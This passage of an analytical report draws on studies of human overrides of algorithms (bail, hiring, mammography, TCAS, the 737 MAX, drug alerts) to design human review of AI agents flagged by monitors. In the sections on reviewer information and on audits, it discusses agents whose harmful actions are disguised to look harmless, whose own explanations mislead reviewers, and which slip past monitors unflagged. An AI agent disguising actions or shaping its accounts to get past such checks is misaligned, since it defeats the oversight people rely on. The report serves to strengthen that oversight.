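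The test was useful, as people hired after its introduction stayed in the job about 25% longer. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. They divided each manager's total by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants. The 445 managers made 22% of the possible exceptions on average. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher had hires who stayed 6% to 7% less time.

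A manager might make many exceptions because the green applicants were unusually weak that month. Hoffman and colleagues could partly check this, despite the selective-labels problem, because the same firm hired some rejected applicants a month or more later. The greens hired this way stayed about 14% longer than the reds whom managers had chosen over them. They also stayed 4% longer than the yellows chosen over them, but that estimate is too imprecise to be sure of. Managers also did not seem to be trading long service for productivity, since exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour in the firms that measured it.

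The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because every green applicant declined. The pattern held in groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where that explanation is less likely. Still, nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions. The study gives good reason to think that the managers who overruled the test most often were doing harm, but not that every exception was a mistake.

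### Two trials in child protection

Two randomised trials give a more favourable picture of human discretion. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 reports. For a randomly chosen group, the teams could consult a risk score much like Allegheny's, and they could ignore it without permission.

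Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Hospital records cover children whether or not an investigator visited them, so this comparison largely avoids the selective-labels problem. The teams did not simply investigate the highest-scoring cases. Their notes suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, they paid more attention to recent changes in the home.

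Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone, or if every score above a threshold had triggered an investigation. Teams that had the score probably did better than either approach would have. These comparisons rely on estimates because the law did not allow a trial group in which the algorithm decided alone. One explanation is that the score predicted how much danger a child was in, while the teams also considered whether another visit would help.

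The other trial, reported by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, covered 4,752 reports of child maltreatment in Northampton County. Supervisors saw a risk score for some of the reports but still made the decision themselves. With the score, they arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer new reports of maltreatment followed.

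Both trials compare people with and without a machine's help. They do not show that each override was right, since a mixture of good and bad overrides could produce the same benefit. They do show that a machine can be useful even when people are free to overrule it, contrary to the pessimism of *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022). Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that, according to most research, people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it, and this requirement is consistent with both the good and the bad results.

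### Breast screening in Germany

In PRAIM, a study of the German breast-screening programme, the machine gave its input only after the person had decided. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's scans, and if either found something suspicious, a meeting of at least three radiologists decided whether to recall her for more tests.

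Radiologists could choose to read a scan in software from the company Vara. It labelled more than half of the scans "normal" in advance. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it displayed nothing at first. If the radiologist called such a scan normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to look again. They could accept or reject the alert.

For each of 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used the software. Its model rated 3,959 of their scans as highly suspicious. The alert appeared for 2,233 of these scans, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers found in this group. The table compares these cases with those in which the software labelled a scan normal but a radiologist was suspicious.

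| | Software suspicious, radiologist at first not | Software "normal", radiologist suspicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scans with that verdict from the software | 2,233 alerts shown | 154,891 labelled normal |
| Scans on which the suspicion went further | 1,077 alerts accepted | 8,032 sent to a meeting |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

Radiologists recalled fewer than two women without cancer for every cancer they found by accepting an alert, compared with about 94 for every cancer they found by overruling a "normal" label. Letting radiologists overrule the software was clearly worthwhile for the 20 women whose cancers were found that way, but the alerts were far more productive. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans labelled normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, compared with the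 17.6% they observed.

The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and only two to three years of follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer. If the radiologists had accepted and rejected alerts at random, about 219 cancers would have been among the rejected alerts. If they were good at telling real alerts from false ones, the number could be close to zero. Until the follow-up is done, PRAIM shows that the alerts were useful, but it doesn't show that letting radiologists reject them was useful.

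The 17.6% figure also depends on statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mostly for scans already labelled normal. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with the software and 6.0 without; the adjusted rates were 6.7 and 5.7. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were of an early, non-invasive type that might never have caused harm.

Similar alerts could suit AI agents. The monitor would withhold its verdict until the user had approved or refused a command, then alert the user only if they had approved something it rated as dangerous. However, most commands can't wait for a second look the way a mammogram can, and German radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans that the model rated as highly suspicious.

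### Information the machine lacks

The better overrides in these studies drew on facts that the machine did not have. In Allegheny, those facts came from the call and the correct records. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which an algorithm replaced managers in assigning cases to analysts. The share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. The managers had been using their own judgment to match cases to analysts.

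But additional information can also make a person's decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues found that the better and weaker bail judges used the facts available to the algorithm in nearly the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

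The researchers also built a model of each group's habits, which used only the facts available to the algorithm to predict whom the judges would release. The better judges outperformed the model of their group, but the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges would therefore have improved by following their own habits consistently and ignoring any other information.

A security reviewer who reads the same log as the monitor lacks the user's private information about the request. The reviewer's overrides may be closer to those of the weaker judges, based on a hunch rather than a fact. A company could require anyone who releases a flagged action to state the fact that the monitor lacked, such as "this is my own test database". None of these studies tested such a rule.

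It also matters who supplies the information. The records that helped Allegheny's workers existed before the call, and the families had not written them. Hiring managers relied on interviews and CVs, in which applicants try to make a good impression, and the managers who most often preferred that evidence to the test made worse hires. An AI agent's account of its own action is more like the interview. If a harmful action is designed to look harmless, reading the agent's explanation gives a reviewer more information than the monitor has but may make the reviewer's judgment worse. To overrule the monitor safely in such a case, the reviewer needs evidence that the agent could not have written or altered, such as an independent record of which files changed or where data went.

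### Feedback on past overrides

Bail judges' years on the job did not predict whether their overrides beat the algorithm. This may be because judges learn about only one of their two possible errors. They can find out that a defendant they released committed a crime, but not that a defendant they detained would have been harmless.

Judges also hear about cases that are poor guides to their next decisions. Angelova and colleagues looked at what happened after a judge handled the arrest of someone for a serious violent crime committed while awaiting trial. A different judge had usually released that person, and the arrest gave almost no information about the next defendants. Even so, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates hardly changed. A reviewer of AI agents who has just read about a spectacular incident could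 react in the same way, blocking harmless actions for a while without getting any better at recognising harmful ones.

Hoffman and colleagues recommend giving hiring managers more feedback about the people they hire, noting that managers seldom work with those people afterwards. The advice is reasonable, but none of the studies in this section tested it by giving feedback to some decision-makers and withholding it from others.

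A company that runs AI agents can see what a blocked command would have done by running it in an isolated copy of the system, whereas a court cannot release a detained defendant just to see what happens. The company can also assign flagged actions to reviewers at random, as the court's rota did with defendants, which makes the reviewers' results comparable. Individual records would then be informative, as they were for bail judges, whose performance in the first half of the study predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

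Assessing an individual this way takes many cases, however. The judges averaged about 610 cases each, and the researchers still considered most individual estimates too imprecise to rank particular judges. In the running example, 610 flagged actions would include about 50 harmful ones, so a company would have to plant additional harmful ones to learn much about one reviewer.

Actions designed to look harmless are harder to learn from. Running a command in a copy of the environment may not reveal damage that comes later or depends on something outside the copy, and a reviewer who approved the command could see no damage and conclude that the approval was right. Planted actions avoid this problem, but they teach reviewers to recognise only the kinds of disguise the company has thought of.

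### A cost for overriding

Allegheny's supervisor approval rule made it harder to dismiss a high score. Workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have carried the mandatory mark before the tool was introduced, and 71% afterwards. The rule did not stop them from overriding mistaken marks. But the tool and the rule were introduced together, so the increase cannot be attributed to the rule alone. Workers also showed a slight automation bias in these cases, which suggests that the rule discouraged some good overrides.

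Overruling a recommendation can have consequences for the reviewer even without a formal rule. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright interprets this as a sign that recommendations changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. A judge may have to answer alone for releasing someone against the advice, but can point to the advice when following it.

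Raising the personal stakes seems to make people follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants when the algorithm recommended it. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the vote. A company that threatens to punish reviewers for releasing a harmful action could expect fewer releases, including fewer correct ones.

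For agents, then, discouraging overrides makes most sense where a wrong override does the most damage, which is usually when a person releases a flagged action that cannot be undone. Requiring a second person to examine the evidence is a better deterrent than blame because it can also improve the decision, though no study here compared the two. Neither protects against a harmful action that looks harmless enough to escape the monitor, because that action runs without an override.

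## Systems in which the machine's verdict binds the person

Some systems go further than discouraging overrides and make the machine's verdict prevail, either by rule or because the person cannot easily resist it. Aviation, hospitals and professional tennis have examples. The results range from a lasting international safety rule to two fatal crashes.

### Two instructions at Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and works independently of controllers on the ground. When another aircraft gets close, TCAS first announces "traffic". If the danger persists, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots normally carry out the instruction by hand and should begin within five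 seconds.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were flying at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last 50 seconds before the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
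| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic" in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS instructs it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
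| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

All 71 people died. In the Tupolev, a copilot who had no duties on that flight twice pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level.

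Only a rule that put TCAS first would have sent the two aircraft in opposite directions. A rule that put the controller first would have failed because the controller had not told the Boeing to change height, so its crew had no instruction to follow in place of TCAS.

The rules in force contradicted each other. The Tupolev operator's manual treated air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. In 1997, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had circulated training material instructing pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it. Another ICAO document left the choice to the pilot's "best judgement and full authority".

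### Why the onboard instruction prevails

Eight weeks after the collision, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) asked governments to ensure that crews followed resolution advisories. (ACAS is ICAO's general name for systems such as TCAS.) ICAO's later wording requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. In Britain, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* imposes the same duties by regulation. The controller may not try to change the aircraft's path between the pilot's report of an advisory and the report that the manoeuvre is over.

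The rule works mainly because pilots accept it, since in most aircraft nothing physically forces them to comply. The international federations of controllers and pilots, IFATCA and IFALPA, advise pilots who decide not to follow an advisory to at least never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. More urgent warnings, such as stall or ground proximity warnings, take priority over TCAS advisories.

There are several reasons to follow the machine. A resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. At Überlingen the two aircraft were approaching each other at over 360 metres per second, which left no time for discussion. TCAS also had fresher information than the controller, because it took new readings every two seconds while his radar picture changed every 12. His radar could not have shown him the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision. Pilots cannot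 rely on looking out of the window either, because they may spot the wrong aircraft, particularly at night. BFU accepted in principle that pilots should have the final decision, but observed that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

Coordination between the two TCAS units matters most, because each instruction is safe only if the other crew follows theirs. A pilot who departs from an advisory for a sensible reason may steer into the space where TCAS has just sent the other aircraft, so predictability is more useful here than even a good pilot's judgment.

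The task is also very narrow. TCAS gives only vertical instructions, and only about aircraft that report their altitude. It gives none close to the ground. Pilots and controllers remain responsible for everything else.

Most decisions about AI agents lack these features. A command to delete old branches can usually wait, and the user may know something that the monitor does not. The closest parallel is an agent that is already damaging a live system, where the harm grows every second and a person would need minutes to understand the situation. For ordinary commands, a binding verdict needs a different justification, such as careful measurements showing that the monitor is much more accurate than the human reviewer.

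Überlingen also exposed a weakness in TCAS and showed that designers of a binding system have to plan for people who do not comply. TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew disobeyed, but only after the aircraft had swapped vertical order and were more than 100 feet apart. Both aircraft were descending together, so they never met this condition. Eurocontrol calculated that a modification developed before the accident would have produced a reversal in time, provided the Boeing's crew had followed it.

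They also have to expect that the other safeguards may already have failed. One controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and his direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe received a warning about the two aircraft more than two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

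The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, the engines made the controls feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS did this when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow.

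On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how the flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain used the electric trim switches on his controls to bring it back up. But releasing a switch reset the software, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

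This happened more than 20 times in under seven minutes. The captain roughly counteracted it until he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. Within a minute the stabiliser had moved so far that the first officer could not stop the dive, even though he was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds (about 42 kilograms) of force. All 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March after a similar sensor failure, killing 157.

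Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would notice an unwanted movement, begin responding within three seconds, and correct it. Nobody at Boeing had decided that the MCAS software should have the final say, but it overrode the pilots by repeating the movement after they corrected it.

Boeing had tested the assumption only in part. Pilots in the simulator experienced an unwanted stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, but not the 2.5 degrees possible at low speed. The tests did not simulate a faulty sensor or the other alarms it would set off. Engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than one, because they expected the crew to correct each in turn. On the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, but the stabiliser kept moving for ten seconds before he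 used the trim switches. According to Business Jet Traveler, a report on the crashes found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator.

Switching off the stabiliser's electric trim would have stopped MCAS. A different crew had done this the evening before, when the same aircraft had the same fault, and had landed safely. Their written report did not mention this or the stall warning that had shaken the captain's control column throughout the flight. The flight manual and the pilots' training did not cover MCAS. While the captain of Flight 610 tried to counteract it, the first officer was looking for a checklist about unreliable airspeed. MCAS works only when the wing flaps are retracted, so the crew had disabled it for almost three minutes by extending them. They then retracted the flaps, apparently without knowing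 that the flaps affected MCAS.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first responded with a procedure. After the Lion Air crash, it ordered crews to follow revised instructions for a stabiliser that moves by itself. After the second crash it grounded the aircraft, and its review, published as FAA (2020), describes the changes to the software that it required before flights resumed:

- MCAS compares two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
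- It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and using the trim switches no longer resets it.
- It stops before the stabiliser has moved so far that the pilots cannot control the aircraft with the column alone.

The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. Many arrangements that rely on human override would fail this standard. An override offers little protection if a person can find it only by diagnosing an unfamiliar fault amid several alarms.

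The same requirements apply to a monitor that can act on a running system, for example by restoring files or withdrawing an agent's access. Its evidence must be independent, and two monitors that read the same log, partly written by the agent, in effect have only one source. There should also be a limit on how much the monitor can change before a person reviews the changes. If a person undoes one of its actions, the monitor should not keep repeating it.

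### A drug warning that doctors could hardly bypass

Hospital ordering systems warn doctors when two drugs may be dangerous together. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Many of these overrides were probably right, as with most flags on AI agents, but doctors can also dismiss a warning that matters.

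A warning can require the doctor to respond before going on. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Randomized Clinical Trial of a Customized Electronic Alert Requiring an Affirmative Response*, using an alert about taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the ordinary ones, so requiring a response brought no improvement.

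The same group then tested an alert that all but prevented clinicians from ordering warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people taking warfarin. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to this alert or to a control group. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 111 of 194 cases with the alert (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%).

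The trial ended early because four patients had received urgently needed drugs late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

If clinicians facing the near-ban had behaved like the control group, they would have held back in about 26 of the 194 cases instead of 111. The near-ban therefore prevented about 85 additional orders, with one known treatment delay for every 21 prevented. It may have prevented more harm than it caused, depending on how many of the 85 patients would have bled and how badly, but the trial measured prescriptions, not bleeding. A hospital can hardly continue a trial when it can identify the patients harmed by delays but knows any benefit only as a probability.

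The software was right that the two drugs interact, but only the doctor could judge whether this patient needed both immediately. A ban on an AI agent's actions can fail in the same way. A rule against sending data outside the organisation is generally sound, but an engineer may urgently need to send a log to a supplier during an outage. A stricter ban makes it more important that someone who can lift it is available at short notice.

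### Tennis umpires under ball tracking

Since 2006, players at leading tennis tournaments have been able to challenge a line call. A camera system called Hawk-Eye then calculates where the ball landed, and its verdict replaces the umpire's. The umpire still makes the first call without the machine's help, whereas in most experiments on automation bias, people saw the machine's verdict before they decided.

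In *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) used tracking data to compare umpires' calls before and after players could challenge them. The umpires' overall mistake rate fell, apparently because knowing that a machine might correct them made them more attentive.

However, the umpires also became more inclined to call balls in. They wrongly called fewer balls out and more balls in. Almog and colleagues attribute the change to the psychological burden of being overruled, which they estimate made umpires care more about wrongly calling a ball out. That mistake is conspicuous because an "out" call stops the rally, so a reversal shows that the umpire interrupted play for nothing, whereas play continues after a mistaken "in" call.

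The total number of errors can fall while one kind of error becomes much more common. Suppose an umpire goes from 60 wrong "out" calls and 40 wrong "in" calls a season to 35 and 55. The total has fallen by 10%, but wrong "in" calls have risen by more than a third. In tennis this hardly matters, because either mistake makes one side lose a point.

Reviewers of AI agents' actions would have a similar reason to let doubtful actions through if their company reversed wrongful blocks, because developers complain about them, but seldom discovered the actions reviewers should have blocked. To counter this, the company would have to correct those misses at least as visibly as wrongful blocks.

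The study compares two periods, so other changes in professional tennis could have contributed to the result. But it is rare field evidence of how people behave when a machine's decision is final, and the change in the umpires' calls fits the incentive they faced.

### When a binding verdict reduces harm

TCAS and ball tracking address questions of fact that the machine can measure better than a person can. Whether two aircraft are about to collide or where a ball is does not depend on what anyone intended. The prescribing alert was factually correct, but the decision also depended on the patient's needs, which the alert could not assess. MCAS did not have reliable data. These cases favour binding verdicts on questions of fact, such as whether a command would send a password to a public website, but not on what the user wanted.

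A machine whose verdict binds people needs good information on average, and it should also lose its authority when that information fails. TCAS shuts down if it loses its altitude data, and the revised MCAS does nothing if its two sensors disagree. The original MCAS kept acting with full force on a reading that the second sensor contradicted. An AI monitor that cannot get the facts it needs should likewise lose any power to act on the system, though it may still be sensible to let it hold an action until a person has reviewed it.

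A machine that can only stop an action usually leaves the situation as it was, and the person affected tends to notice and object. The harm from its mistakes is the harm caused by the delay. A machine that can start or force an action can create a new danger, as MCAS did in an otherwise flyable aircraft, so it needs much stronger evidence and tighter limits.

Stopping an action is safe only if the action can wait. An aircraft on a collision course cannot pause, so TCAS has to direct the crew to act. The four patients in Philadelphia could not wait either. Most of an AI agent's actions can wait, but interrupting some of them does damage. Halting a transfer between two databases may leave records split between them, and blocking a security update during an attack may leave the attacker inside the system. Before a company gives a monitor binding power to block actions, it should identify the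 tasks in which an interruption does damage and decide how to handle them.

For the rest, when a monitor's block is binding, the person can still refuse actions the monitor allows, so a harmful action has to get past both checkers. Coding agents already have a few such blocks, which are rules that no message from the user can lift. None of these four cases supports letting a monitor's approval force an AI agent to take an action that a person has refused. The nearest is TCAS, where refusing is dangerous because the other aircraft is already moving, and even there the pilot may refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft.

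## Dividing limited review time

Human reviewers can refuse or release only the actions they have time to examine. Their review budget is the number of actions they can examine properly in a given period. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes large organisations where review capacity was scarce even before agents began proposing code changes.

### How a review budget sets the threshold

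Suppose the 10,000 actions in the running example are one day's work and a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag. In five and a half hours, the reviewer can examine 110 actions, just enough to cover the 109 flags. If the company then lowers the threshold so that the monitor flags all ten harmful actions and 190 harmless ones (invented figures), the reviewer has 200 flags but time to examine only 110.

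If the reviewer keeps to three minutes per action, the backlog grows by 90 flags a day and reaches 900 after ten working days, which is more than eight days' work. If the reviewer tries to keep up, each action gets 99 seconds, and hurried verdicts may let through more harm than the lower threshold prevents.

The company can also let its software settle the unread flags by default. The table shows the results if the careful reviewer reads 110 of the flags in random order. This reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of harmless ones.

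| Arrangement | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original threshold, all 109 flags read | 2.8 | 5 |
| Lower threshold, unread flags run | 5.6 | 5 |
| Lower threshold, unread flags stay blocked | 1.1 | 91 |
| Lower threshold, enough reviewers to read all 200 | 2 | about 10 |

If flagged actions run when no one has read them, lowering the monitor's threshold doubles the harm. Reading the highest-scoring flags first avoids that increase, but the lower threshold still has no benefit, because the reviewer reads the same flags as before and the additional actions run unread. A company that lets unread actions run should therefore lower the threshold only until the flags fill the reviewer's available time. If unread actions stay blocked, a lower threshold still prevents harm, but the monitor in effect has the final say on the 90 actions a day that no one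 reads.

More reviewers would help, but agents can increase their output faster than a company can hire. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

### Ranking by harm prevented per minute

A suspicion score does not measure how much harm an action would do, or whether a reviewer could recognise the danger in the time available. For an action that would otherwise run, the benefit of a review is

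harm prevented per minute = p × c × H ÷ t

where p is the probability that the action is harmful, c is the chance that the reviewer would catch it, H is the harm it would do and t is the number of minutes the review takes. The table applies this to three actions, with invented figures.

| Action | p | c | H | t | Harm prevented per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a test folder that has a backup | 30% | 90% | 1 | 2 | 0.14 |
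| Run a long script on a live database | 10% | 40% | 100 | 60 | 0.07 |
| Send customer records to a new address | 2% | 80% | 500 | 5 | 1.6 |

Ranking by score puts the folder deletion first and the transfer of customer records last. But an hour spent reviewing actions like the transfer prevents 96 units of harm, compared with about 8 for actions like the folder deletion.

The script comes last because it is slow to read and its dangers are hard to see. Those are reasons not to spend an hour on it, but they don't justify letting it run. The company could keep it blocked until the agent splits it into smaller steps or tries it on a copy of the database. Once an action stays blocked by default, the benefit of reviewing it becomes saving legitimate work from delay.

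The inputs are also hard to estimate. A company can learn p from past cases only if it knows which actions were really harmful, and it can learn c only by testing its reviewers.

Reviewers also differ from one another, so a company has to decide who reads which case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeCCaF. One model estimates from past verdicts how likely each reviewer is to be right about a given case. A solver then divides a batch of cases among the reviewers and an automated classifier, taking into account how serious each type of error is and giving nobody more cases than their limit. The company can change the limits every day, for example when someone is on holiday.

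The researchers tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts, each with a different error pattern, shared the flagged applications with the classifier. Across six combinations of error costs and flagging rates, DeCCaF did about as well as the alternatives or better, and it cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. The analysts' accuracy did not depend on how many cases they had already read, so the test did not account for fatigue.

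Alves and colleagues also object to Mozannar and Sontag's method of training the model and the deferral rule together. A model trained that way is weakest on the cases it is trained to hand over to reviewers, and it has to decide those cases itself if the reviewers are absent or overloaded.

### Random audits of unflagged actions

Reviewing flags, in any order, doesn't show which harmful actions the monitor missed. A second monitor could also raise 109 flags, 9 of them correct, but miss 50 harmful actions instead of one. Its reviewers would see the same number of correct flags and false alarms. A company that tunes its monitor only on reviewers' verdicts could therefore make it worse without noticing. Each time the company raises the threshold for flagging, false alarms fall, but any additional harmful actions the monitor allows go unrecorded. The company may mistake the resulting drop in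 correct flags for better behaviour by the agents.

A random audit can find such misses, but a small one rarely will. In the running example, an audit of 100 of the 9,891 unflagged actions has about a 1% chance of including the harmful one.

A clean audit does set an upper limit on the harm. If a share u of the unflagged actions is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all harmless is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

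u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so after n clean audits, the 95% upper bound on the share of unflagged actions that are harmful is about 3/n. For 100 audits it is 3%, or nearly 300 of the day's unflagged actions. Since the monitor caught only 9, the audit cannot rule out that it misses 97% of harmful actions. After 3,000 clean audits, or 30 days at 100 a day, the bound is 0.1%. That still allows about ten misses for every nine harmful actions caught.

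Finding a harmful action is much more informative than finding none. If 100 audits turn up one harmful action, the best estimate is that about 100 of the day's unflagged actions are harmful, which would justify an immediate search for the rest.

The 3/n rule assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful action. If the auditor catches only a share c of them, the bound rises to about 3/(c × n). With the correlated errors described earlier, the careful reviewer catches only about 30% of the monitor's misses, so 100 clean audits give a bound of 10% instead of 3%.

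The company can also concentrate audits where misses are more likely or more damaging. Suppose the missed action has a 50% chance of being among the 1,000 unflagged actions with the highest scores. Auditing 100 of those would find it 5% of the time, five times as often as spreading the audits over everything. To estimate the overall miss rate, the company then has to weight each group's results by the group's actual share of the actions. It also has to keep auditing low-scoring actions, because they will include any harmful action that looks harmless.

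Over-sampling also helps measure how well reviewers or monitors perform. In one of Jarmak's examples, 2% of the items are defective, so an ordinary sample of 100 contains two defects. Missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

### Automation that depends on fresh audits

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) makes audits a condition for letting a machine act alone. A model scores payments for fraud. Low scores are candidates for automatic approval and high scores for automatic blocking, and analysts decide the rest. The company sets a limit on the error rate for each automatic action and audits payments at random. When the true outcomes arrive, often weeks later, it calculates an upper bound on the error rate and adds an allowance for how much the risk may have changed since the audited payments took place. If the total exceeds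 the limit, the payments go back to the analysts.

For one day in a set of online payments, the company had results from 6,643 audits, which were 15 days old on average and showed 85 errors. The error rate was 1.3%, with an upper bound of 1.9%, just under the 2% limit. This example included no allowance for change. The system therefore approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. Of the approved payments, 1.5% turned out to be fraudulent.

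Auditing too little or too much increases the number of payments people have to review. With a three-day delay before outcomes arrived, people had to review 27.0% of payments at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, and 37.6% at 30%. Analysts decided more cases themselves at the 5% rate because the company lacked the evidence to automate much, while at 30% the audits took up the time that automation had saved.

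Audits become weaker evidence of the current error rate as they age. If the company assumed that the error rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the share of payments decided automatically fell from 84% to 5%. Deng proves that without some assumption about how the error rate changes, no number of past audits can guarantee the present rate. Somebody has to choose the assumed daily increase, and no single value suits every system. A value that ended all automation in three datasets had almost no effect in a fourth.

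Deng's results also support ranking by both harm and score. Among automatically approved payments in one data set, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the number of payments. In another data set, its share of the money was only about one twenty-third of its share of the number of payments.

Deng simulated the audits on historical records in which the correct answers were known. Agents pose a harder problem because serious harm is much rarer than fraud. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged actions are harmful, a company would need about 30,000 clean audits. A new version of the agent or its monitor could also immediately make the earlier evidence outdated. The framework is still a useful model for routine, reversible actions, where a company can tolerate a higher error rate, so it needs fewer audits.

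### Why people miss rare harm

Auditing unflagged actions is also difficult because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

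The rarity of each type of target matters, as well as the rarity of targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly sees risky deletions may therefore still overlook an unusual leak.

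Sending people only flagged cases should improve detection because harm is far more common among them, although it did not in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant. An audit has the opposite effect because harm is rare among the actions it covers. The auditor in the running example would see one harmful action in almost 10,000, so an audit that finds no harm is probably weaker evidence than the 3/n rule suggests.

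### Long sessions

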